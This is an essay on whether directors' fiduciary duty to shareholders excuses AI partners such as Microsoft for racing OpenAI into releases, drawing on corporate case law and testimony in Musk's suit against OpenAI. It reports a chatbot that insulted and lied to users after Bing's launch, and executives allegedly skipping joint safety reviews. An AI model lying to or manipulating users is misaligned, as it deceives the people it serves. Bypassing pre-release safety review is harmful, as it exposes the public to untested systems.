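# Fiduciary duty to shareholders as an excuse for racing in AI partnerships

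## The argument and the duties it relies on

Building a frontier AI model costs billions of dollars. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic get much of that money from a few far larger technology companies. These partners, which include Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, also supply the labs' computing power and sell their models. Critics accuse the partners of hurrying the labs into releasing models before anyone knows how safe they are. A common reply is that the partners have no choice, because their directors owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, with care and without self-dealing. The reply raises a question of corporate law, whether this duty obliges anyone to race, and an ethical question, whether it would excuse the harm that racing does to other people.

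Geoffrey Hinton, a critic of racing, is one of the best-known people to repeat the premise. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and in 2023 he left Google after a decade there so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. About 41 minutes into an interview released on June 3 on *Big Technology Podcast* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hinton said that, as he understood it, the big AI companies have a duty to try to maximize profits for shareholders. He said the law requires this of them, but that they are not "legally required to not wipe out" human beings. He did not think it good that publicly listed companies were "in charge of our future."

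Those words come from a machine transcript, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility*, which has "fiducial" where Hinton presumably meant "fiduciary." A tidier version in Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* drops the phrase "as I understand it." The omission matters slightly because Hinton is a computer scientist, and the phrase marked his statement about corporate law as an impression.

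He meant the remark as a criticism. In the same interview he described Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, as "caught in a bind" because it has to raise money to keep up with its competitors, which makes it hard to stick to its original purpose. His remedy was regulation, which he compared to the steering wheel of a very fast car.

An executive could also use the same premise to excuse a company. A year earlier, in another interview, Hinton had told the podcast host Steven Bartlett that YouTube and Facebook show people whatever will make them indignant. The companies do whatever brings in more profit, he said, because "they're legally obliged to do that" (The Singju Post, 2025). Bartlett turned this complaint into an excuse for the companies: "So we almost can't blame the company, can we?" Hinton didn't take up the question of blame. He answered that capitalism needs strong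 rules, so that a company can make its profit only by doing things that are good for people in general.

### The defence in four steps

Spelled out, the defence runs like this:

1. The law requires directors to maximize shareholder value.
2. In an AI partnership, maximizing shareholder value means pressing the lab to launch sooner.
3. Courts will hold directors liable if they refuse.
4. Nobody is to blame for doing what the law requires.

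The defence needs all four claims. People tend to state only the first, which is about the law, and let listeners fill in the other three, which have most of the problems.

Having a duty is different from being liable for breaching it. A court can hold that a company exists to make money for its shareholders and still refuse to punish directors who pursue that goal slowly, cautiously or badly. If courts behave that way, a director who declines to hurry a lab has little to fear, whatever the company's official purpose. A director who does hurry the lab can then say only that the law allowed the decision, which is a much weaker excuse to give someone who has been harmed than that the law forced it.

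Whether speed increases shareholder value is a business question. Launching first may win customers who never leave, but launching a dangerous model may bring lawsuits, new regulation and a collapse in the share price, and a director who cares about value over twenty years could reasonably want the lab to wait. Nobody knows in advance which choice will pay better, so an executive can describe almost any decision afterward as the one that shareholders' interests demanded. Cory Doctorow criticizes the doctrine for this reason in Pluralistic's *Shareholder supremacy and the precog CEO* (2026), calling it a bright-line test that is "totally unfalsifiable." The duty can't explain why a partner in an AI project hurried, because it could equally have justified waiting.

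Events in September 2026 made the link look even weaker. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on September 12 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development and put safety ahead of growth, even at a cost. But *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) found that some technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. The episode shows that leading AI executives can publicly call for a slower pace without treating it as a betrayal of their investors. It is weaker evidence about what one company could do alone, because the proposal was for a coordinated slowdown, and a company that slows down along with its rivals gives up much less than one that slows down while they carry on.

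The claim about blame is moral, and no judge can settle it. Someone who says "the law required it" might be offering a justification, meaning that the act was not wrong in the circumstances, or an excuse, meaning that they did wrong but deserve less blame or none. The two call for different replies.

Court rulings can be used to test the legal claims about the duty and about liability. The business claim can be tested against an actual partnership, especially the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, about which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has testified under oath. If the law does not compel companies to maximize profit, Hinton's case for regulation survives, since companies may well pursue profit anyway. But responsibility for racing then shifts from the law back to the people who chose to race.

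### Who owes what to whom

Directors and officers owe two fiduciary duties to their own company. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and to give each decision the attention a sensible person would. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and to put the company's interests ahead of their own.

The duty of loyalty is the older and stricter of the two, and its most famous statement comes from the New York case *Meinhard v. Salmon*, which Latsonas (2026) retells in *The Punctilio of Humanity*. Meinhard and Salmon had gone into business together to lease and develop a property. As the lease was running out, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable deal, and Salmon took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon had breached his duty, because the opportunity grew out of the shared venture and he should have disclosed it. Judge Benjamin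 Cardozo wrote that such a duty demands "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive," meaning strict and uncompromising honesty. The court faulted Salmon for benefiting himself at his partner's expense, not for failing to maximize profits.

An AI partnership involves at least two companies, whose directors owe different duties. Microsoft's directors owe their duties to Microsoft, not to OpenAI or the public. Microsoft is also a shareholder in OpenAI's operating company, with a stake that Latsonas puts at roughly 27%. OpenAI's directors decide when OpenAI launches a model, and because the operating company is a public benefit corporation, they must balance investors' financial interests against a stated public benefit. A Microsoft director who invokes "the shareholders" can only mean the people and funds who own Microsoft, not OpenAI's owners. The duty to Microsoft's shareholders does not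 require OpenAI's directors to hurry.

The defence depends on shareholder primacy, the view that a company should ultimately be run for the benefit of its shareholders. Latsonas gives a strong version, writing that a traditional for-profit corporation has the "single aim" of maximizing its stockholders' profits. Many people, including Hinton, take that to be the law, but the law varies between countries. Ahern (2026), a legal scholar at Trinity College Dublin, treats shareholder primacy as one of four models of the directors' duty to act in the best interests of the company. Another is "enlightened shareholder value," the British approach, under which directors still work for shareholders but must have regard to employees, the community and the environment. American law falls toward the shareholder end of that range, but even there, putting shareholders' interests first doesn't settle how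 hard directors must push for them.

How hard they must push depends largely on the business judgment rule, the courts' presumption that directors who were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith decided properly. *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that the rule exists because directors work with limited information, and courts do not expect them to foresee every risk or prevent every failure. Deciding when to release a new kind of AI model is among the most uncertain business decisions.

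Shareholders who want to challenge the directors anyway usually bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, typically against its own board. Any money recovered normally goes to the company. In a recent derivative suit, a shareholder accuses Alphabet's directors of too little caution, the opposite of the complaint the defence predicts. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, the shareholder alleges that the board ignored warnings that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints, and so brought on a costly wave of litigation. A filed complaint shows only what somebody was willing to argue.

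None of this gives the public a claim of its own, and Hinton's argument is stronger on that point. Corporate law mostly leaves harm to outsiders to other areas of law. Economists call such harm an externality, and the judge in the Delaware case *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* gave the classic example of a firm that can profit by polluting if no legal mechanism makes it bear the cost. Where such a mechanism does exist, fiduciary duty does not excuse a company from it. Directors who knowingly have their company break the law to earn more breach their duty of loyalty, even if shareholders profit.

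### Which state's law applies

The United States has no general federal law of directors' duties. American courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated, wherever its offices are. For most of the big partners that has meant Delaware. Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle were all Delaware corporations in 2025, as was Nvidia, the chipmaker that has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, still treats Delaware's Court of Chancery as the place where shareholders would sue Nvidia's board. Tian worries that the directors defer too much to their chief executive and fail to ask him hard questions, which is another complaint about weak supervision. Companies can change states, as Tesla did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024 after a shareholder vote.

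Microsoft is an important exception among these partners, given its history with OpenAI. It is a Washington corporation, so its directors are subject to section 23B.08.300 of that state's code. The Washington State Legislature's *General standards for directors* (2023), which gives the text as certified in September of that year, requires a director to act in good faith, with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person in a like position," and in a way the director reasonably believes to be in "the best interests of the corporation." The section does not contain the word "profit" or "shareholder."

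The Washington statute does not expressly order Microsoft's directors to maximize profit. But courts have to interpret the phrase "the best interests of the corporation," and a judge who believes in shareholder primacy can read it as the best interests of shareholders. Washington judges also look to Delaware's much larger body of decisions for guidance.

In 2007, some Washington legislators tried to specify what directors could consider when judging what was best for the corporation. House Bill 1111, *An Act Relating to the duties of corporate directors* (2007), would have let them consider employees, customers, suppliers and creditors. They could also have considered the state and national economies, the effect on local communities, and the company's long-term and short-term interests. The House gave the bill its first reading on January 10, 2007, and sent it to the Judiciary Committee.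 The history note under the certified section lists only the original act of 1989, so the bill had not become law by September 2023.

People on either side could cite the bill. A believer in shareholder primacy would say that there would be no need for the bill if directors were already permitted to consider these other interests, and could point out that it listed them "in addition to" those of shareholders, which suggests that the shareholders' place was already secure. An opponent would say that the existing phrase is broad enough to cover workers and communities, so the bill would only have made this explicit. The bill's failure is poor evidence for either reading, because legislatures let bills die for many reasons, including lack of time. Even if it had passed, the bill used the word "may", so it would have allowed directors to consider the public without requiring them to.

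Believers in shareholder primacy have a somewhat better argument from the structure of the code. The Washington State Legislature's *Washington Business Corporation Act* has a separate chapter for "social purpose corporations." It is hard to see why founders would need this special form if ordinary directors could already put a social purpose first. The argument is fair against directors who want to sacrifice the company's interests to some other goal, but it has little force against a director who thinks that patience serves the company.

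The statute also gives that director considerable protection. Directors may rely on reports from officers, lawyers and other experts whom they reasonably believe to be competent, unless they know something that makes the reliance unwarranted. A director who meets the section's standards is not liable for any action, "or any failure to take any action." Suppose Microsoft's engineers advise the board that a model from OpenAI needs six more months of testing, and the directors, after proper study, decline to press for an earlier launch because they believe a disaster would cost Microsoft more than a delay. Under the statute's wording, they have done their duty. Directors who relied on a reassuring safety report to press for the launch, knowing the report was wrong, would be in a much worse legal position.

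## Microsoft and OpenAI

On May 11, 2026, Satya Nadella had an opportunity to make the fiduciary argument under oath. He testified before a federal jury in Oakland, California, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it at least $38 million, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival lab, xAI. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Microsoft faced a claim of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, which means knowingly helping someone misuse assets donated for a charitable purpose.

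### What Nadella said about shareholders

According to the court report in Piedmont Exedra, a California news site, Nadella described Microsoft as a for-profit business responsible to its shareholders. He said it had bargained for the best terms available and had taken a large risk, especially by investing $10 billion in 2023.

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff gave reporters a stronger version after court, saying that Nadella had confirmed a "fiduciary duty to maximize profit for Microsoft" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

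The difference matters because a chief executive can say that Microsoft is responsible to its shareholders without saying that he must earn them the largest possible profit, or how soon. Toberoff also had a reason to put it strongly, since he was arguing that a company bound to chase profit had helped choose the directors of a charity. Nadella's exact words remain uncertain because one version is a reporter's paraphrase and the other is an opponent's summary.

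Even if Toberoff was right, Nadella's understanding of his duty would not change the Washington statute that governs Microsoft's directors, which doesn't mention profit. In the reported testimony, Nadella was explaining the terms of an investment, not the timing of a launch. Few people would object to a duty to bargain hard before investing $10 billion, but that duty doesn't determine when OpenAI should release a model.

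### How Microsoft could influence OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026). It also built supercomputers for OpenAI and supplied it with cloud computing, at a discount in the early days. OpenAI badly needed the computing power. Its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified that the founders had realized in 2017 that they would "need a big computer" to make further progress.

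In return, Microsoft received OpenAI's know-how and an exclusive license to sell products built on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own. Microsoft earned money from OpenAI's payments for cloud services, a share of OpenAI's profits and the return on Microsoft's investment. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, put the company's total revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion.

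The contracts also gave Microsoft a close view of OpenAI's work and some say in it. Microsoft could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, a number due to grow to one for every ten OpenAI employees. It could also take part in "major decisions" that affected how it commercialized OpenAI's technology. A launch date could easily count as such a decision, though the court reports don't describe Microsoft using this right to bring a launch forward.

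The $10 billion deal gave Microsoft less formal power over OpenAI than Fortune (2023) suggested at the time. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn described something close to a transfer of control, saying that OpenAI was "lending the company to Microsoft" for a period that depended on how quickly OpenAI could make money. But only a few teams within Microsoft could see the code and weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of OpenAI's models, according to a news-agency summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting in Lokmat Times. OpenAI's nonprofit board could also still dismiss the chief executive, which it did later that year.

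The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, citing what some members called a "consistent pattern of lying," but he was back within days. By November 18, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that could employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reported that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring them over, but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to fire Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board because it made the employees' threats to leave more credible.

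Nadella then helped shape the new board. GeekWire reported that he objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. He said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored his advice. He mostly suggested general business leaders, and testified that he "didn't think the challenge was safety."

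Microsoft clearly had more influence than its contracts gave it. According to the reported testimony, Nadella used that influence to protect the investment and to keep competitors off the board. A board with less experience of AI safety may have been more willing to approve fast launches, but that is different from Microsoft pressing for them.

### Legal compulsion or commercial strategy

Musk's lawyers used internal documents to argue that Microsoft had been after profit from the start. Nadella hardly disputed this, testifying that the arrangement had always been commercial. The documents help explain Microsoft's commercial motives.

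In an April 2022 email, as Microsoft prepared to invest the $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. When IBM built its personal computer in the early 1980s, it relied on a small supplier, Microsoft, for the operating system, and Microsoft ended up with the better business. Nadella feared that Microsoft would make IBM's mistake by depending on OpenAI for the most valuable part of its products.

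He called the investment a "one-way door." He testified that Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Microsoft's chief technology officer gave a similar motive. *Microsoft Exec Backed OpenAI Deal Amid Concerns, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported that he had proposed the investment to stay competitive, despite initial concerns about whether the nonprofit's donors had agreed to a for-profit partnership.

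The other main document is a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to the company's board. It gave a target return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money. The target was also a cap, because any profits left after OpenAI had paid its investors their targets were to go to the nonprofit. From 2025 the target would rise by 20% a year, with a further adjustment for inflation. Four such increases would bring it to about $191 billion before inflation. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo remarked that this was "not bad," Nadella replied that Molo should also write down "zero" or "negative," because Microsoft could have lost its money.

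The rising target created a financial reason to hurry, mainly for OpenAI. The longer OpenAI took to pay, the more it would owe and the less would be left for the nonprofit. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, criticized the increases for reducing the nonprofit's share. But this pressure came from a contract that the two companies had negotiated and were free to renegotiate.

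The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* concluded that Microsoft invested because its chief executive feared irrelevance, not because he believed in a nonprofit's mission. One email can't really rule out that he had both motives. Fear of irrelevance is still a commercial motive. As reporters described them, neither the email nor the memo shows anyone at Microsoft saying that the law left the company no choice.

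A defender of Microsoft could answer that directors serve shareholders by acting on such fears. That is a fair defence of the investment as one reasonable way to serve them, but it doesn't show that the investment was the only way. Nadella stressed that nobody else had been willing to back the lab and that the money might have been lost. If fiduciary duty had required the investment, the directors of every company that passed on it would have breached their duty, which can't be right.

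Nadella has also turned down quick revenue. In June 2026 he told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that Microsoft had decided against selling raw computing capacity to a group of new AI labs. *微软CEO深度访谈*, a Chinese-language account of the interview by 卜, reports that he called such sales "easy money." He preferred to keep the capacity for business customers, Microsoft's own products and its research. The choice was hard because a capacity shortage had caused Microsoft's cloud revenue to fall slightly short of expectations in January, and investors were worried. He defended it as better for the company in the long run, and in September he also supported a slower pace of AI development. Both positions are hard to reconcile with a belief that the law obliges a chief executive to take the fastest available profit.

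### The new terms of 2025 and 2026

The companies rewrote their deal in 2025, when OpenAI's operating company became a public benefit corporation. Microsoft exchanged its share of profits for a stake of about 27%, with no cap on what it could earn. According to Piedmont Exedra, it also gained rights to whatever OpenAI develops after reaching artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that at least matches human abilities across most tasks. Under the original agreements, its rights to new technology would have ended at that point. Nadella suggested in court that Microsoft could have expected a larger stake if OpenAI had become an ordinary company.

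Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their partnership in 2026. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive, though it runs through 2032, and OpenAI can now offer its products through any cloud provider. GeekWire cited a report by *The Information* that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft under the new deal are capped at $38 billion. Microsoft has also launched three AI models that compete with OpenAI's, but it remains an important seller of OpenAI's technology. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Microsoft had just launched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Foundry, its platform for building with AI models.

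These changes make it harder to say what pace would suit Microsoft's shareholders. Without a cap, Microsoft gains more if OpenAI grows quickly. But if a badly tested model led to a disaster, Microsoft could lose much of the value of its stake, which Quartz put at around $135 billion. Microsoft's investors can also sue over the partnership on other grounds. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* describes one such case.

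### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

The best evidence that Microsoft hurried comes from products it launched itself using OpenAI's models. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a submission to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit.

The companies set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its later deployment in a product. Staff documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including by attacking the model themselves and, where appropriate, by bringing in outside evaluators. In its review, the board also looked for capabilities nobody had yet noticed. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished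 product. It told the British government that GPT-4 was among the models that had gone through the joint process.

It did not mention that GPT-4 had apparently reached the public before the board cleared the model. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in *The New Yorker* based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022. OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored."

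OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by accident. Altman didn't mention it during a board meeting, and Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally afterward. Someone at OpenAI must have known earlier to have advised against it, but the summary doesn't make clear who.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told *The New York Times* that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company confirmed that they had after the investigation appeared. The claims about the missing clearance and OpenAI's advice, however, still rest on the magazine's interviews and documents.

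Public signs of the test had existed for years. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported in early 2023 that Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called "Sidney" in India the previous November, and that the chatbot already had the problems that later became famous. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models." Microsoft may well have used earlier models in 2020, but that doesn't describe what people in India were using two years later.

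If the investigation is right, Microsoft went around a safety check it had helped to create, which is worse than pressing a reluctant lab to move faster. A duty to shareholders is a poor excuse, because Microsoft had set up the check voluntarily and, by its own account, "well ahead of regulation." Its managers evidently thought they could wait for a review and still meet that duty, which had not changed by 2022.

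### The launch of Bing's chatbot

Microsoft released the chatbot more widely in February 2023. That June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft beforehand to go more slowly. According to a summary on TechYes, OpenAI's team warned that it was risky to release a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 too early, and that reducing its inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Within days of the launch, users found that the chatbot could insult them, lie, sulk and claim to identify its enemies. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, then spent months getting the chatbot to handle long ones again.

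Microsoft gave a more favorable account in its submission to the British government. It wrote that it had worked with OpenAI on extensive red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. It said its experts then tested the chatbot itself over numerous rounds before a limited preview, and that it released the product in stages to fix problems before more people had access.

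Both accounts can be true, since a company can test a product heavily and still launch it before the people who built the underlying model think it is ready. But the staged release caught the problem only by exposing members of the public to it, and Microsoft imposed the five-turn limit after they had complained. The episode supports the charge that Microsoft hurried, but not the excuse that fiduciary duty required it to, because Microsoft had other ways to look after its shareholders than launching a chatbot that insults customers.

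### Haste inside OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders also hurried, apparently without pressure from Microsoft. On May 6, the court saw a video of the sworn pretrial deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, Murati answered "no."

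According to TokenFeed, a less established source, Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel at the time, and made sure the model went through the board anyway. If so, the safeguard worked that time because Murati checked the chief executive's claim.

McCauley gave similar testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. According to a news report on SarkariForms, she said that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance to skip a safety review before the model's launch in India. This was probably the episode that Murati described. It can't have been Microsoft's 2022 test, which also involved India, because OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023.

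Accounts also conflict over whether GPT-4 Turbo ever had its review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo asked Schizer to assume Altman had released the model without one, which is hard to reconcile with TokenFeed's account. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

A clearer case came in 2024, when Sun Journal reported that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush new tests on GPT-4o that were meant to prevent catastrophic harm. OpenAI's own leaders had set a May launch date, and the team had to finish the tests in time to meet it. The report relied on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

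Microsoft may have contributed to this haste indirectly. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. When a lawyer asked about the computing power that OpenAI got through deals such as the one with Microsoft, she agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Having taken $13 billion from Microsoft, OpenAI had to sell something eventually. But this does not show that Microsoft chose a release date, and OpenAI's leaders owed no duty to Microsoft's shareholders.

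### The verdict

The trial was unlikely to settle who was to blame for racing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers at the outset that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The jury was also only advisory, so the judge would make the final ruling, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026).

Microsoft's lawyers had focused on Musk's long silence. One of them, Jay Jurata, asked Nadella whether Musk had contacted him to object to the partnership's announcement in 2019, the exclusive license to GPT-3 in 2020 or the $10 billion investment in 2023. Nadella said no each time, adding that he and Musk had each other's phone numbers.

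On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped them do it. A verdict for Musk would not have tested the fiduciary argument either, because his claim against Microsoft concerned its role in the alleged breach, not what its directors owed their own shareholders.

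## Dodge v. Ford and eBay v. Newmark: the duty to seek profit

The first step of the defence, that the law requires directors to maximize shareholder value, has support in American case law. People who believe it usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919, and *eBay v. Newmark*, which a Delaware judge decided in 2010. In each case, the people who controlled a successful company said openly that they weren't running it to make as much money as possible for shareholders. Minority shareholders sued and won part of what they wanted. Neither ruling binds the Washington courts that would judge Microsoft's directors.

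### Henry Ford and the Dodge brothers

The Ford Motor Company earned almost $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held more than $52 million in cash. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the company had paid $41 million in special dividends between December 1911 and October 1915. Then Henry Ford, its president and the owner of 58% of its shares, said the special dividends would stop. Shareholders would still get the regular dividend of $1.2 million a year, about 2% of the latest annual profit.

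Ford told the newspapers that his ambition was "to employ still more men" and to spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as he could. To do this, he would put most of the profits back into the business. He planned a vast plant on the River Rouge near Detroit, where the company would make its own steel. He also cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, even though the company already couldn't build enough cars to meet demand. John and Horace Dodge, who together owned a tenth of the shares, estimated that the price cut would cost $40 million a year. In November 1916 they sued, asking the court to order a dividend and stop the expansion.

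The Dodges were also Ford's competitors, having founded their own car company in 1913 and used their Ford dividends to fund its launch. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, argues that the brothers understood well how Ford's monopoly, the new plant and the missing dividends were connected, and that they sued both to stop the expansion and to get the money.

Henry Ford could have offered a good business defence, which Bainbridge (2023) sets out in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*. As Ford cut prices, the company's share of new car sales rose from about one in ten in 1909 to more than four in ten in 1917. In 1914 he doubled the going wage to $5 a day, and staff turnover fell from more than 400% a year to 15%. But Ford didn't argue any of this at trial. He testified that he wanted to do as much good as possible for everybody concerned, and "incidentally to make money."

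The judges took Ford at his word. They wrote that a company like his exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders." Directors could choose how to pursue that end, but they couldn't replace it with another. They could build a hospital for their workers, which the judges regarded as an incidental business expense, but they could not adopt "a general purpose and plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others."

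Each side won something. The judges upheld an order for a special dividend of about $19.3 million, half the company's cash in July 1916 minus the special dividends it had paid since the Dodges sued. The brothers were due about $1.9 million of it, and Ford, who had fought the payment, was due about $11 million.

But the judges threw out the lower court's order against the expansion. They said that "judges are not business experts" and that a company must often make plans "for a long future." This half of the ruling is a problem for anyone who cites the case to defend haste, because it let Ford build his plant even though shareholders would have to wait years for any return on it.

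### craigslist and eBay

The Delaware case, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, concerned craigslist, a website for classified ads. According to Chandler (2010), craigslist ran largely as a community service, with about 34 employees in an old Victorian house in San Francisco. It charged only for job ads in some cities and apartment listings in New York. eBay had more than 16,000 employees and tried to make money from everything it offered.

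In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist for $32 million. Half of the money went to the departing shareholder, who had been pressing craigslist to charge for more of its ads, and half went to founder Craig Newmark and chief executive James Buckmaster, who owned the remaining shares. Their agreement with eBay allowed it to compete with craigslist, but it would lose some of its rights as an investor if it did.

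In June 2007 eBay launched a competing site, Kijiji, in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its craigslist shares, and it refused. The two men consulted lawyers for six months and then, on January 1, 2008, used their control of the board to take three measures. eBay challenged all three before William Chandler, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery.

| Measure | Effect on eBay | What Chandler did |
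|---|---|---|
| A rights plan, or "poison pill" | Kept it from buying more shares or selling its whole stake as one block | Cancelled it |
| A new share for every five on which a shareholder gave craigslist a right of first refusal | Cut its stake to 24.9% when it declined the offer | Cancelled it |
| A staggered board, with one of three seats up for election each year | Ended its power to elect a director by itself | Let it stand |

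The argument about profit arose over the poison pill. If someone acquires more than a set percentage of a company, a pill typically lets the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply, which makes a takeover very expensive. Newmark and Buckmaster said they needed one to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Chandler found instead that they had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing, and he called giving services away "a sales tactic" rather than a culture.

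Chandler also rejected the directors' reasoning as a matter of law. He admired their wish to serve communities, but they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken millions of dollars from eBay, so they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He would not let them justify the poison pill with a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly seeks not to maximize" that value. The case is probably the best modern authority for the first step of the defence, because Chandler used the word "maximize" in a ruling against directors who had rejected that goal.

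In eBay v. Newmark, Chancellor Chandler objected to the share offer mainly because it was unfair. Newmark and Buckmaster had approved, as directors, a deal with themselves as shareholders. They already held rights of first refusal over each other's shares, so they gave up very little to get new ones, while eBay would have had to give up its freedom to sell to anyone. He upheld the staggered board because the directors had a sensible business reason to keep a competitor out of confidential meetings.

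Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for its free ads. eBay hadn't asked him to, so we can't be certain how he would have ruled. But he wrote that when the business judgment rule protects directors, the court won't question a rational view that higher pay, charity or a particular culture will eventually help stockholders. eBay would have had a hard time proving that free ads were irrational, since they drew the huge audience that employers and landlords' brokers paid to reach.

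Microsoft's position looks a little like eBay's, since it owns a minority stake in OpenAI's operating company and also competes with it. But Chandler relied on craigslist being an ordinary for-profit corporation, and OpenAI's operating company is a public benefit corporation.

### Do directors have to maximize profit?

Lynn Stout, a law professor who taught at UCLA, thought lawyers had made far too much of Henry Ford's defeat. Legal History Blog's *Stout on Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford (1919)* (2007) posted the abstract of her best-known attack on the case. *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (Stout and Macey, 2008) summarized a debate between her and Jonathan Macey of Yale. Stout argued that no modern jurisdiction follows a rule that directors should maximize shareholder wealth, and that the goal is inefficient anyway.

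She called the famous sentence about stockholders' profit "an offhand remark," meaning that the judges hadn't needed it to decide the case and later courts could ignore it. She thought the case was really about a controlling shareholder mistreating minority shareholders. She also argued that courts protect directors whenever anyone can connect their decision to a possible future benefit for shareholders, however unlikely.

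Bainbridge borrows Macey's convincing answer to the first argument. The Michigan judges could order a dividend only if the directors had abused their discretion. They found an abuse because Ford was running the company mainly for the benefit of people other than the shareholders, so they had to decide whom he was supposed to benefit.

Stout's second argument, that both cases were conflicts between majority and minority shareholders, is harder to dismiss. Ford owned most of the company and was withholding money from two minority shareholders who were also his competitors. eBay was a minority shareholder in a company whose other owners resented it. Judges may be quicker to step in when a majority is squeezing out a minority.

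But Delaware judges have said similar things about large public companies with no controlling shareholder. In *Katz v. Oak Industries* (1986), Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try, within the law, to maximize stockholders' long-run interests. In *Revlon*, decided the same year, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who have put a company up for sale must get the best price for its stockholders. At other times they may consider workers or communities, as long as stockholders get some related benefit.

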